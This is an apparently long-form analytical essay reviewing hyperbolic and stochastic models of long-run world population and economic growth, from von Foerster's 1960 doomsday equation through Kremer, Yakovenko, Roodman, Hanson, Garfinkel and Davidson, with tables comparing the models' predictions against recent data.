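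MacEachern describes a letter to von Foerster from a housewife in Wolfville, Nova Scotia, who had read about his paper in November 1960 and saw at once that it left out whether women could choose how many children to have. She was pregnant again in middle age, with two teenage daughters and a part-time job, and wrote that women in her country had "no real choice". She argued that overpopulation would soon be regulated if women could have only the children they wished for, a prediction that has held up better than von Foerster's formula. He wrote back that he agreed wholeheartedly.

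### Kremer's regression

Kremer's 1993 regression of growth rates on population uses a longer record, starting a million years ago. On data up to 1960, it estimates B at 1.22, with a standard error of 0.11. If the standard error is right, the 95% range is about 1.0 to 1.4, which easily rules out exponential growth (B = 0) and only just includes the value published in 1960.

The two estimates of B can imply quite different dates for the singularity, although they look similar. If population is growing at 1.9% a year, the singularity is 1/(0.019 × B) years away, which is 52 years for B = 1.01 and 43 years for B = 1.22. Counting from 1960, the growth rate of the 1950s would therefore put it in about 2012 or 2003. Von Foerster and colleagues got a later date because their curve, fitted to two thousand years of population levels, implied growth of only 1.5% a year in 1960, which was below the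 actual rate.

The more serious limitation is that the data stop at 1960, which leaves out nearly all of the evidence against the hyperbola. Kremer knew in 1993 that growth had been slowing for decades. There is a good reason to stop there, since a theory of Malthusian economies should be tested on Malthusian economies. But the regression then describes population only while the feedback loop was working, and can't be used to predict when the loop would stop.

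Kremer covered the later decades with his fuller model, in which population growth first rises with income and then falls once people are rich enough. The model reproduces the recorded rise and fall in the growth rate, though the fall was already known when he published in 1993.

### Twelve thousand years of data

The physicist Yakovenko made the most thorough recent fit in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025), using population estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He found that no single hyperbola fits the whole period. From 10,000 to about 3000 BCE, growth was close to exponential and extremely slow, with population doubling about every 1,900 years. Growth then gradually sped up.

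Yakovenko describes both periods with a single equation:

dN/dt = N/T + N²/C

Dividing by N gives a growth rate of 1/T + N/C, a constant plus a term that rises with population. At small populations the constant dominates and growth is nearly exponential. As the population rises, the second term becomes much larger than the constant, and growth approaches the hyperbola with B = 1. In this first fit, T is 2,800 years, the two terms are equal when the population reaches 390 million (around 1190), and the singularity is in the year 3130.

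Population left this slow path in about 1700, and Yakovenko needs a second set of parameter values from then on. With these values, the hyperbolic part of the growth is about four times as strong for the same number of people, and the singularity comes eleven centuries earlier, in 2030. His date is close to the one from 1960, but this agreement is therefore weaker support than it looks. Both curves give about 580 million people for 1700, but for the year 0 the 1960 formula gives 95 million and Yakovenko's curve gives about 190 million. Von Foerster and colleagues could fit one smooth curve to two thousand years of data partly because they had different early estimates.

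Yakovenko attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. His evidence is that atmospheric carbon dioxide rose linearly with population from 1700 to 2000. That would happen if fossil fuels enabled population growth, but also if more people burned more fuel, and his equations include both effects. The crossover date of 1693 is also rather early for coal and steam to have affected the whole world.

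To find the singularity, Yakovenko plots 1/N against the date. If B = 1, the plot is a straight line that reaches zero at the critical time. This method requires assuming B, but unlike the log-log plot, it doesn't require choosing the critical time in advance. From 1800 to 2000, the points lie close to a line that reaches zero in 2030. After 2000, they bend above the line because the population grew more slowly than the hyperbola predicts.

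The date still depends on an assumption about how the curve bends. Yakovenko assumes that population follows a symmetrical peak centred on the critical time, in effect rounding off the hyperbola's spike. Under this assumption, 2030 fits well, but neither 2040 nor 2050 can be made to fit the data after 2000. He accepts that both later dates fit the data up to 2000 decently if the assumption is dropped. *End of the world in 2026?*, which lets readers adjust the 1960 curve, suggests that a singularity around 2100 also gives a reasonable fit if the exponent is 1.17.

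The assumed shape also mistimes the slowdown, the most important change in population growth. Yakovenko's curve closely matches the level of population over more than three centuries, but it puts the peak growth rate in about 1998, at just under 1.6% a year. The actual growth rate averaged 2% a year from 1960 to 1975 and had been falling for three decades by 1998.

Yakovenko also uses his fit to forecast that population will peak at 8.23 billion in 2030 and fall to 5.8 billion by 2062. The UN's figure for 2026 is already higher than that peak, though Yakovenko fitted the World Bank's numbers, which are slightly lower than the UN's. The levels are therefore close, but the growth differs more clearly. His curve adds about 115 million people between mid-2023 and mid-2026, whereas the UN's figures rise by about 210 million. The UN expects the peak in the mid-2080s. Yakovenko argues that the UN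 has been moving its projected peak earlier and will probably continue to, and that his main findings would hold even if the peak came a decade or two later than he forecasts. Even so, a peak in 2030 now looks very unlikely.

### A forecast or a warning

People who knew von Foerster or have studied his papers mostly deny that he was making a forecast. Rocha, who discussed the paper with him, says in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) that the aim was to show, tongue in cheek, that past trends could not continue and that people should act before finite resources forced them to. Von Foerster worked in cybernetics, the study of self-regulating systems, and Rocha thinks his larger point was that extrapolating from such systems' past will fail. This explanation is not a late excuse, since Time reported in 1960 that von Foerster did not really believe the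 population would become infinite.

The text partly supports this reading. Its subtitle says that population will approach infinity "if it grows as it has grown", and its last page proposes a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold the population steady. But von Foerster and colleagues also made unconditional claims. They wrote that they could "predict doomsday within approximately 10 years" and concluded "with considerable confidence" that technology would keep up with population for at least three more generations. So far, the claim about technology has held up well for food.

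MacEachern notes that von Foerster had trained as a magician and finds that he never broke character in public, so his intentions may not be fully recoverable. They also matter less than what a reader could have learned from the formula in 1960. The formula failed as a population forecast and was less accurate than assuming constant growth. It can't fail when read as a conditional statement, because no population can become infinite and growth had to leave the curve by 2026.

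The conditional reading still gives some information, because the predicted singularity was so near. Exponential growth at the 1950s rate is also impossible in the long run, but it would take about 560 years to reach one person per square metre of land, whereas the hyperbola reaches that density about eleven hours before the singularity. Anyone who believed growth was hyperbolic had reason to expect a break within their children's lifetimes, and it came within a decade.

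But nobody could tell from the hyperbola what the break would be. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that stabilising the population meant cutting the birth rate by about half, to a little over two children per family, and birth rates have since fallen by about that much. They thought such a cut would be extraordinarily difficult, and mentioned suggestions such as legislation and heavy taxes on larger families. They expected the task to get harder because the gap between birth and death rates was "widening every minute", but the gap was narrowing by the end of the 1960s.

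## A random-growth model of world output

Growth in world output has slowed less than population growth since the 1960s because people have become richer. Output growth fell from about 5% a year then to 3.6% in the 2010s. Roodman modeled gross world product (GWP) rather than population because he thinks output better measures a society's capacity to innovate. His model makes chance part of the growth process, so unlike a smooth curve, it gives a range of possible explosion dates and a probability that output never explodes. The median explosion date is 2047 in both the 2020 paper and the version he posted to arXiv in May 2026.

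### Why chance belongs inside the equation

Kremer's regression gives each interval its own random error. But when growth depends on the level, a shock also changes growth in every later year.

Suppose output follows a hyperbola with B = 1 and is growing at 1% a year, so the singularity is 100 years away. A single shock then either multiplies or divides output by 1.25. The table compares the effects in each case with those under exponential growth of 1% a year.

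| Years after the shock | Hyperbolic: good luck | Hyperbolic: no shock | Hyperbolic: bad luck | Exponential: good luck | Exponential: no shock | Exponential: bad luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 50 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 75 | 20 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 80 | infinite | 5.0 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 1.8 |

Under exponential growth, the lucky economy is still 25% ahead after 75 years. Under hyperbolic growth, it is five times as large as it would have been, and the unlucky one is half as large. This is because good luck brings forward the period of very fast growth, while bad luck only postpones it.

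When the growth rate rises with the level of output, the distribution of future output has a fatter upper tail, meaning that extremely high outputs are more likely. With a fixed average growth rate and fixed percentage noise, the logarithm of output spreads evenly above and below its average, and the chance of an enormous output falls quickly with its size. With hyperbolic growth, a few lucky paths can reach infinity while output on the typical path is still modest. Roodman suspects that a regression like Kremer's, whose errors have the same limited spread everywhere, gives such extremes too little weight.

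### The equation

Roodman's solution is to let shocks arrive at every instant:

dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y)·dt + σ·√(Y·Y^(1+B))·dW

Here Y is GWP, and dY is its change over a very short time dt. The term s·Y^(1+B) is the hyperbolic growth of the earlier sections, which in this model comes from people reinvesting part of what they produce. The term δ·Y adds growth or decay at a constant percentage rate. Because δ is negative in all of Roodman's fits, this term represents losses, such as when buildings decay or people forget skills. Together the two terms make up the drift, the growth that would occur without random shocks.

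The last term contains the shocks. Each dW is a tiny random step, as likely to be up as down and independent of everything before it. Because these steps partly cancel, their typical total grows with the square root of time, so it is about ten times as large over a century as over a year. The constant σ sets the size of the shocks, and the square-root factor in the term makes them larger when output is larger.

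Dividing by Y gives an average growth rate of s·Y^B + δ, with noise proportional to Y^(B/2). As output rises, growth becomes faster and more erratic. Economists call an equation with a drift and continuous random shocks a diffusion model. It applies to intervals of any length, which matters here because the first two observations are 5,000 years apart and the last two only nine.

### Explosion as a fall to zero

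Most equations like this one have no exact solution. Roodman chose the noise term so that his would have one, through the substitution

X = Y^(−B)

On a smooth hyperbola, this is the quantity that falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the critical time. With noise and wear, the equation becomes

dX = (b·X + c)·dt + σB·√X·dW

where b = −Bδ and c = −Bs + σ²B(B+1)/2. The σ² part of c arises because the relation between X and Y is curved, so equal ups and downs in output do not cancel out in X.

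The mathematician William Feller solved this equation, known in finance as the Cox-Ingersoll-Ross model, in 1951. His solution gives the probability of every possible value of X at a later date, given its value now. Roodman can therefore calculate how probable each recorded GWP figure was, given the one before it, and then find the values of s, B, δ and σ that make the whole record most probable.

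The substitution also makes the explosion date easy to understand. With GWP in billions of 1990 dollars and Roodman's preferred estimates, X was 0.77 in 10,000 BCE and about 0.0021 in 2019. It drifts down by about 0.000072 a year, which would take it to zero in a little over 28 years, in 2047. At zero the noise vanishes and, because c is negative, nothing raises X again, so output stays infinite once it becomes infinite. Roodman also tried a version in which X bounces back from zero, but it fitted worse.

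The drawback of this convenience is that B sets how quickly both growth and noise rise with output, so the two rates cannot be estimated separately from the data. Roodman warns that the model may misjudge the randomness of history as a result, and his preferred estimates suggest that it does. Under these estimates, random shocks typically changed output by about 0.5% in a single year in 10,000 BCE and by about 10% in 2019. Yet in his yearly data since 1950, growth has stayed between −0.7% and 7.3%.

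Overestimating the noise also makes the model harder to refute. If shocks of 10% a year were normal, a decade or two of growth below its predictions could easily be due to chance.

### The data and their weights

The preferred series has 36 observations, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. Roodman took population before 1500 mostly from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, and population for later centuries from the economic historian Angus Maddison. He took income per person from Maddison for the years 1 and 1000 and from 1500 onwards, and set it at a subsistence level of $400 a year for 10,000 BCE. He filled the gaps before 1500 by assuming that income per person rose and fell with population.

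The ancient part of the series therefore largely tracks population. Between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE, population rises 42-fold and GWP 49-fold. The assumption about income can also be wrong for particular centuries. Income per person falls slightly between 1300 and 1400 under this assumption, although historians think average incomes in Europe rose after the Black Death.

A longer version adds three earlier dates, using population estimates that the ecologist Edward Deevey published in 1960. The earliest is 125,000 people in 1 million BCE. Roodman prefers to leave these dates out, partly because the estimates are so conjectural and partly because language probably emerged only 40,000 to 50,000 years ago. Before that, he suggests, a new technique may have spread no faster than the descendants of the people who invented it.

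Roodman gave the early figures less weight because their quality is poor. He took margins of error from HYDE, a database of historical population and land use, and weighted each observation by 1/(1 + 2h²), where h is the margin as a fraction.

| Date | Margin of error | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | ±100% | 0.33 |
| 1 CE | ±75% | 0.47 |
| 1700 | ±25% | 0.89 |
| 1900 | ±5% | 0.995 |
| 2000 onwards | ±1% | 1.00 |

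The ancient figures still matter a good deal, since 21 of the 36 observations are from before 1500. Lower weights also don't correct errors that are all in the same direction, which are quite possible because historians have often copied or adjusted one another's estimates.

### The estimates

Roodman fitted the model to four versions of the data. The final column of the table gives the average growth rate that each fit implies for 2019, calculated from his estimates.

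| Data | B (standard error) | Median explosion date (standard error) | Implied growth in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 million BCE, yearly after 1950 | 0.518 (0.028) | 2060 (9 years) | 4.9% |
| From 1 million BCE, ten-yearly after 1950 | 0.629 (0.041) | 2041 (7 years) | 8.5% |
| From 10,000 BCE, yearly after 1950 | 0.429 (0.042) | 2073 (14 years) | 4.4% |
| From 10,000 BCE, ten-yearly after 1950 (preferred) | 0.552 (0.049) | 2047 (8 years) | 7.1% |

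In the preferred fit, doubling output raises its growth rate by about 47%. Roodman uses his theory of many inputs to estimate from this how quickly ideas get harder to find. His estimate corresponds to a β of about 0.8 in the earlier notation for the idea production function, compared with the 4 he gets from US data since 1930. So he sees no clear sign that ideas became sharply harder to find over the whole 12,000 years, even if they have done so recently.

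Using yearly instead of ten-yearly figures after 1950 moves the preferred date from 2047 to 2073. Roodman prefers the ten-yearly figures because of business cycles. Growth tends to slow after an unusually good year as the economy returns to its trend, and in a yearly fit this counts as evidence that higher output slows growth, which lowers B. His argument is reasonable, but if the model were right, the spacing of the data would hardly matter. The 26-year difference, which is much larger than the standard error of 8 years, is therefore evidence that something in the model is wrong.

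The implied growth rates are another reason to doubt the 2047 date. World output grew by 3.6% a year between 2010 and 2019, well below the 7.1% implied by the preferred fit and below the rate implied by every other fit. According to the preferred fit, much of the acceleration needed to reach infinity by 2047 should already have happened. Average growth in this model depends only on the level of output, so a period of slow growth changes the forecast only by slightly lowering output and slightly changing the parameter estimates. A hyperbola with the same B that started from the actual growth rate of 3.6% would reach infinity in about 50 years, around 2070.

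### How firm the date is

To test whether errors in the ancient figures could be driving the result, Roodman shifted the whole series in line with the margins of error. In one test, he cut GWP in 10,000 BCE by 63% and later figures by progressively less, down to about 1% for recent years. This lowered B to 0.492 and moved the median date to 2050. In the other, he nearly tripled the earliest figure and raised later ones by progressively less, which gave a B of 0.616 and a median date of 2043. Higher ancient output implies slower early growth, so growth must have responded more strongly to the size of output to reach its modern rate.

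He also tried GWP estimates by the economist Brad De Long, which end in 2000, and stopped his own series there for a fair comparison. The median explosion date was 2022 with De Long's figures and 2031 with Roodman's. He meant this to test the choice of data, but it also shows how the forecast has moved. On his own series, the median explosion was 31 years away in 2000 and still 28 years away in 2019.

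The date depends even more on which series the model is fitted to. Roodman fitted it to three others, though he considers it less suitable for them. The median date is 2175 for world population, 2028 for GWP per person and 2065 for income per person in France, which he uses to represent the richest economies. The two income fits are poor. In both, a typical history simulated from 10,000 BCE explodes before 6600 BCE.

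The standard error of 8 years covers only uncertainty about the median explosion date. Even if the parameters were known exactly, the date would still be random. With the preferred estimates, Roodman's formula for the explosion time puts 90% of explosions between about 2039 and 2059. Neither figure accounts for the possibility that the equation is wrong.

### Why randomness does not prevent the explosion

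Starting from output in 2019, the preferred fit gives a probability of about 1 in 10⁶⁹ that output never becomes infinite, although Roodman had hoped that adding chance would make infinite output possible but not inevitable.

The probability of escaping the explosion is so small because wear can overcome growth only in a tiny economy. In the preferred fit, the two balance when world output is about $70 million a year, and output in 2019 was about a million times that. The world would escape the explosion only if bad luck nearly wiped out the economy. But this probability assumes that the model is exactly right. The chance that the model is wrong is larger by dozens of orders of magnitude, so the calculated probability is almost no help in judging how likely an explosion really is.

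Starting from 1 million BCE, the million-year fit gives a 97.8% chance that output never explodes, and only one of 99 simulated histories took off. Either humanity was very lucky, and only such lucky histories contain people who can study them, or the model leaves out something important. Roodman thinks it certainly leaves out a great deal. It has only one variable, so it cannot include the Malthusian balance between income and population, and it uses the same parameters before and after language emerged.

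### Comparison with constant growth

Setting s to zero makes the average growth rate constant, so growth no longer speeds up as the economy gets larger. Output still receives random shocks, and their size can still vary with the level of output. Roodman compared how well the two versions explain the same data. A test statistic above 3.8 would reject constant growth at the usual 5% level, and the preferred data give 61.7. The other three versions of the GWP series reject it about as strongly.

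World output grew by about 0.04% a year between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE and by 3.9% a year between 1950 and 2019. A single average growth rate with moderate shocks is unlikely to produce both.

The result is good evidence that growth has been faster when output was higher. It is much weaker evidence that growth rose smoothly as a power of output, because the test compares constant growth with only one alternative. The test would also reject a constant rate if history consisted of a few long periods of steady growth, each faster than the last. The case for acceleration is weaker still for France, where the statistic is only 5.8. The French series has fewer observations, but it is also closer to what economists usually mean when they say growth in rich countries has been steady.

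### Where history departs from the model

In simulations starting from 10,000 BCE, actual output stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated paths. Roodman calls the model the best statistical representation of world economic history he has seen. However, he fitted the parameters to this same history, and the paths spread very widely, so staying near the middle is not a demanding test.

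The substitution allows a simpler check. If growth were perfectly hyperbolic, X would fall by the same amount every year. The preferred fit predicts an average fall of about 0.07 per thousand years, which can be compared with the actual falls, calculated by applying B = 0.552 to Roodman's data.

| Period | Average fall in X per thousand years |
|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE to 1 CE | 0.068 |
| 1 to 1700 | 0.031 |
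| 1700 to 1820 | 0.089 |
| 1820 to 1913 | 0.145 |
| 1913 to 1960 | 0.123 |
| 1960 to 1990 | 0.108 |
| 1990 to 2019 | 0.052 |

The model's predictions are about right on average, but growth departs from them for generations at a time. Growth was slower than predicted for most of the Common Era, then faster from the Industrial Revolution until late in the twentieth century, and has been slower again since about 1990. Independent shocks should rarely produce such long runs.

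Roodman finds the same problem in formal tests. If the model were right, each observation would be equally likely to fall at any percentile of the distribution predicted from the one before, and these percentiles would show no pattern from one observation to the next. The preferred fit passes the test for equal likelihood, although Roodman notes that this may only be because there are so few observations. It fails the test for no pattern, with a p-value of 0.007.

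In his out-of-sample tests, output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the model's predictions from earlier history. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though each prediction accounted for the growth before it. All four observations from 1990 onwards were at low percentiles. He concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than the model implies.

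### Instability in either direction

Roodman offers the model as what the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called an outside view, which starts from how similar cases have turned out. For world output, he thinks a reasonable inside view, which starts from the details of the present case, is that growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less as population levels off and poorer countries finish catching up. The long record suggests to him that this inside view underestimates how much growth rates can change. Still, he does not expect infinite output or treat 2047 as a literal forecast.

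Roodman mainly concludes that the human system is unstable. In his words, "stable models of long-term development" are "unrealistic". Output might soar, most plausibly because of AI, or it might collapse because people exhaust natural resources or cause some other catastrophe. He thinks a mixture of the two is more likely than either alone.

In an online discussion, one reader objected that Roodman had fixed a small inconsistency in how researchers estimate the curve but had learned nothing new about whether an explosion is coming. The criticism is fair about the date. If the growth rate rises with output, output goes to infinity with or without random shocks, and estimating the curve better cannot show that the old relationship still holds. But the random model did make it possible to measure how unusual the nineteenth century and recent decades were, which was not possible with a smooth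 curve alone.

The fit also supports only half of Roodman's conclusion. It provides strong evidence that growth has sped up greatly in the past, but gives a modern economy practically no chance of collapse. The possibility of collapse comes from his separate simulation with natural resources, in which he chose the depletion rate instead of estimating it from data.

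## One accelerating curve or several growth eras

World output has departed from Roodman's curve for generations at a time, running ahead during the Industrial Revolution and falling behind in recent decades. These departures may be noise around a single accelerating curve. Or, as many economic historians believe, the growth rate may have been fairly steady for long periods and jumped between them. Either way, growth is much faster now than in ancient times, but only the single curve implies that it should still be speeding up.

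### Hanson's growth eras

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, modelled world output since two million BCE as a combination of exponentials. His simplest version adds together a foraging, a farming and an industrial economy, each growing at a constant rate from the start. The faster-growing economies begin too small to notice until they overtake the rest. To fit the data, he needed a fourth exponential, doubling every 58 years, between farming and industry. He found it hard to interpret except as a way to make the industrial transition more gradual.

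In the version he preferred, which he revised in 2000, Hanson replaced addition with a formula that has an adjustable sharpness, a:

combined output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the output of the old economy and y that of the new one. If a is 1, the combined output is x + y. The combined growth rate is an average of the two economies' rates, weighted by x^a and y^a, so a high value of a makes growth switch quickly from one rate to the other. The last column of the table, calculated from Hanson's estimates, shows how long the new economy's weight takes to rise from 10% to 90%.

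| Era | Doubling time | Largest part of output from | Sharpness of transition (a) | Length of transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | – | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 2.4 | about 2,400 years |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 0.094 | about 430 years |

The transition to farming took more years than the transition to industry but was much sharper relative to the pace of growth, lasting less than three of farming's doubling times. Hanson suggests that farming replaced foraging because the two competed for land and labour, whereas industry and farming helped each other. Better farming freed workers for factories, and industrial technology improved farming.

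The estimated doubling time of 6.3 years for the industrial era is odd, because world output has never grown nearly that fast. In this model, the world economy is only halfway through the industrial transition, and growth should eventually reach about 11% a year.

Hanson reports average errors of 1.8% for the sum of four exponentials and 1.7% for the version in the table, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004. However, each of his models has eight adjustable parameters and a simple hyperbola has at most three, so his models should fit more closely.

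Hanson's test on data up to 1900 is more informative. The simpler version, a sum of four exponentials, predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it grew 37-fold. His preferred version predicted only 22-fold growth because it put the industrial transition about forty years too late. The simpler version's accuracy is impressive, although he chose its form after seeing the whole record.

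Each era had grown more than a hundred times as fast as the one before, and Hanson also counted the growth of animal brains as an era before foraging. If the next jump in growth rate matched one of these earlier jumps, output would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The abstract of a later version gives a doubling time measured in "days, not years". In his blog post *Testing My Growth Model*, he predicts a doubling time of a month or less within a century or so, and expects the change to take no more than five years.

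These forecasts extrapolate from two or three jumps, and they depend heavily on how the eras are joined. In the model that adds four exponentials, the next doubling time could be anywhere from 0.05 to 4 years. The start date of the next era is no more certain. If the industrial era had produced only as many doublings of output as foraging or farming did, the next era would have begun in 1976 or 1996. Other ways of counting put the start between 2067 and 2120.

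### Why a run of eras resembles a hyperbola

In Hanson's preferred version, output doubled 8.9 times during the foraging era, and the growth rate then doubled 7.9 times with the move to farming. Output doubled another 7.6 times under farming, and the growth rate doubled 7.2 times with the move to industry. On a log-log plot of growth rate against output, these eras form a staircase with steps of similar width and height. A straight line through the steps has a slope of about 0.9. This slope is the scale exponent B, so with the individual steps smoothed out, the eras look like hyperbolic growth with B = 0.9.

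The eras also get shorter, as a hyperbola's doubling times do. Farming needed about 7,000 years for its 7.6 doublings. For the same number, industry at full speed would need 48 years and an era that doubled output every two weeks would need 15 weeks. The era after that would be over in less than a day. If the sequence of eras never ended, their lengths would add up to a finite time, by the end of which output would be infinite. Roodman makes this point about Hanson's model, though Hanson expects physical limits to stop the process within a few decades of the next jump.

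A rough plot therefore can't distinguish the two readings. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) plots output against its doubling time and finds the Industrial Revolution almost perfectly on trend, in what it calls a very crude analysis. A regular series of growth eras would fit that trend as easily as a smooth curve. Within each era, the growth rate would stay constant, whereas under hyperbolic growth it would keep rising.

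### How good the ancient figures are

Researchers need reliable figures for the period between the spread of farming and about 1500 to tell whether growth sped up within the farming era. The many published population totals for this period rarely differ by more than 30%, but their agreement is weak evidence that they are accurate, because researchers have borrowed figures from one another. According to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), Maddison drew heavily on McEvedy and Jones's atlas for all his estimates before 1500. Kremer, Roodman and De Long also used the atlas, and Hanson adopted De Long's output series.

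Ancient incomes are even less certain. De Long noticed that between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, income per person was higher when population was growing faster. He assumed that this relationship had held for a million years and used it to calculate ancient incomes from population growth. He estimated that income per person rose from $404 to $494 between the years 1 and 1000, while Maddison later estimated that it fell from $467 to $453.

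The foraging era in Hanson's model depends almost entirely on two population estimates, ten thousand people in two million BCE and half a million around 750,000 BCE. They imply a doubling time of about 220,000 years, close to the value he reports. Roodman found an apparent arithmetic error in the source of the later estimate. The source's assumptions about land area and population density give 9.65 million people, more than twice the usual estimate for 10,000 BCE. With that correction, there would be no steady foraging growth for Hanson's model to describe. Roodman's preferred fit avoids the problem by starting in 10,000 BCE.

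### Garfinkel's critique

Kremer's theory implies that growth accelerated throughout the farming era. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, found very little evidence that it did. He traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He thinks the rise in growth around the Industrial Revolution could just as well have been a one-off change as the continuation of an ancient trend.

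The atlas figures show why the question is hard to settle. World population in the atlas is about 4 million in 10,000 BCE, 5 million in 5000 BCE, 170 million in 1 CE, 425 million in 1500 and 1.6 billion in 1900. The table gives the growth rates these figures imply and shows how the rates change if the figure for 1 CE is wrong by a factor of 1.5.

| Period | Annual growth, as recorded | If 1 CE was 50% higher | If 1 CE was a third lower |
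|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 5000 BCE | 0.004% | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| 5000 BCE to 1 CE | 0.07% | 0.08% | 0.06% |
| 1 to 1500 | 0.06% | 0.03% | 0.09% |
| 1500 to 1900 | 0.34% | 0.34% | 0.34% |

In the recorded population estimates, the growth rate jumped when farming spread, stayed about the same for more than six thousand years, and jumped again after 1500, which looks like a series of eras. But if the population in 1 CE was a third lower than recorded, the growth rate also rose between the two jumps, as a hyperbola requires. Both population figures are well within the 75% margin of error that the HYDE database gives for that date.

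Garfinkel also fitted the hyperbolic equation to population growth up to 1700. The confidence interval for B ran from about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes exponential growth and excludes Kremer's value of about 1. B became clearly positive only when he added data from around the Industrial Revolution or gave extra weight to long intervals. In the second case, the result was mainly due to the single interval in which farming began. Garfinkel has little confidence in these regressions because the data are so poor.

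Roodman replied that the important question is whether B is above zero, since any positive value leads to a singularity. Garfinkel accepted this. His interval includes values such as 0.3, so it doesn't rule out hyperbolic growth before 1700, but it doesn't provide evidence for it either.

Roodman's sensitivity checks don't fully answer the complaint about poor data. Shifting the early output figures changed B only slightly, but the checks move neighbouring figures in the same direction by similar amounts. They don't test an error in the 1 CE figure alone, which could hide or create acceleration during the farming era.

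B is stable in these checks largely because it depends on the contrast between ancient and modern growth. Output grew by 0.04% a year before 1 CE and by 3.9% a year after 1950, when it was typically about 1,800 times as large. These figures alone imply a B of about 0.6, close to Roodman's 0.55, whether growth rose smoothly between the two periods or jumped once in 1800. A precise estimate of B is therefore not evidence that growth followed the curve in between.

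The AI researcher Paul Christiano defended continuous acceleration in the comments on Garfinkel's post. He agreed that the figures for 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use, but pointed out that discarding them also removes some of the best evidence against a smooth curve, since growth in those centuries was slow. He argued that a model with three exponentials needs more parameters than a hyperbola and fits the data after 1500 terribly. He considered continuous acceleration the simpler hypothesis and thought it should be the default when the data are weak.

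Garfinkel answered that a change lasting several centuries need not look like one exponential overtaking another. The early part of the acceleration may also have had an unusual cause, since potatoes and maize from the Americas may have sharply raised population elsewhere after 1500. He thinks the differences between foraging, farming and industrial societies matter at least as much as simplicity. This part of the dispute is about prior beliefs, which the ancient data are too weak to change much on either side.

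Roodman told Garfinkel that he found episodic acceleration quite plausible, but objected that nobody had offered a simple theory of it. He also objected that Hanson's equations, taken literally, imply that the seeds of industry were already growing two million years ago. Hanson suggests that a faster kind of growth becomes possible only once the economy reaches a certain size. Growth would then depend on the level of output, as in a hyperbolic model, but would speed up in jumps.

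### Predictions for recent growth

The two readings also differ about the present. With B = 0.552 and a critical time of 2047, the formula for noise-free hyperbolic growth, 1/[B(t_c − t)], gives

2019: 1/(0.552 × 28) = 6.5% a year

2026: 1/(0.552 × 21) = 8.6% a year

The 2019 figure is slightly below the 7.1% in the earlier table of Roodman's fits because the 7.1% comes from his full equation and the actual level of output.

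The International Monetary Fund estimates that world output grew by just under 3% in 2019, shrank by about 3% in the pandemic year of 2020 and grew by more than 6% in 2021. From 2022 to 2024 it grew by between 3% and 4% a year. Output rose by about 15% between 2019 and 2024, compared with 43% under the formula. The pandemic explains part of the gap, but growth afterwards returned to roughly its old rate, which is less than half the rate the formula gives for those years.

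In 2024, output was about 20% below the formula. Roodman's model gives roughly a one in six chance of a shortfall at least that large, because it includes random shocks of about 10% a year. With shocks that size, output could easily be 22% off course after five years. But actual growth has been much steadier than this. If typical shocks were 2% a year, which is closer to what has happened since 1950, the shortfall would be nearly five times the typical error and would be strong evidence against the curve.

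A longer test gives a similar result. When Roodman fitted his model only to data through 2000, he got a B of 0.595 and a median explosion date of 2031. With those values, the noise-free formula predicts that output would grow almost fivefold from 2000 to 2019, but actual output only doubled.

In Roodman's out-of-sample tests, output was surprisingly high in the nineteenth century and surprisingly low from 1990 onwards. A single jump in growth that later levelled off would produce this pattern. The tests can't help with the dispute about ancient growth, because fits to the earliest data often failed and became stable only around 1500.

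Hanson's models also overpredict growth, but by less. His preferred version implies 5.5% in 2019 and 5.7% in 2026, and his sum of four exponentials implies a steady 4.6%. De Long's series adds about 0.7 percentage points a year to growth after 1800 to account for better and more varied goods, so the figures to compare with measured growth are around 5% and 3.9%. The sum of exponentials, the steadiest of the models, has therefore come closest to recent growth. This favours eras over a single curve for the recent past, but a forecast that growth would stay at its recent average would have been more accurate than either.

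### How far to trust the curve for this century

Davidson thinks the hyperbolic model predicts too much growth for recent decades because it assumes that higher output still increases population growth, a feedback that broke down around 1880. On this view, slow growth since 1960 confirms that the theory works only while the feedback loop is intact, and is not evidence against the theory's account of the earlier acceleration.

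For the same reason, Davidson doesn't think the model justifies expecting growth to accelerate this century by default. The model's median forecast for the first year in which world output grows by more than 30% is 2043, with an 80% range from 2034 to 2065. Davidson would take such forecasts seriously only if AI systems could replace human workers widely enough to restore the loop.

This defence of the mechanism is reasonable, but it undermines the predicted date. Roodman's fit includes output up to 2019, and well over a century of that data comes from after the loop broke. A new loop running through AI would have its own strength and starting point, and a curve fitted to the output of farmers and factory workers provides no estimate of either.

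Davidson also weighs the evidence for separate eras against the evidence for a single curve. Most papers on very long-run growth emphasise a structural change around the Industrial Revolution, and Roodman's difficulty in fitting that period supports them. Kremer's comparison of five regions that had little or no contact before 1500 supports the single curve. The regions' ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE. Two random rankings of five have a 1 in 120 chance of matching exactly, but Eurasia may also have led because it had more plants and animals that people could domesticate. Davidson concludes that the feedback between population and ideas probably mattered a great deal but wasn't the only factor.

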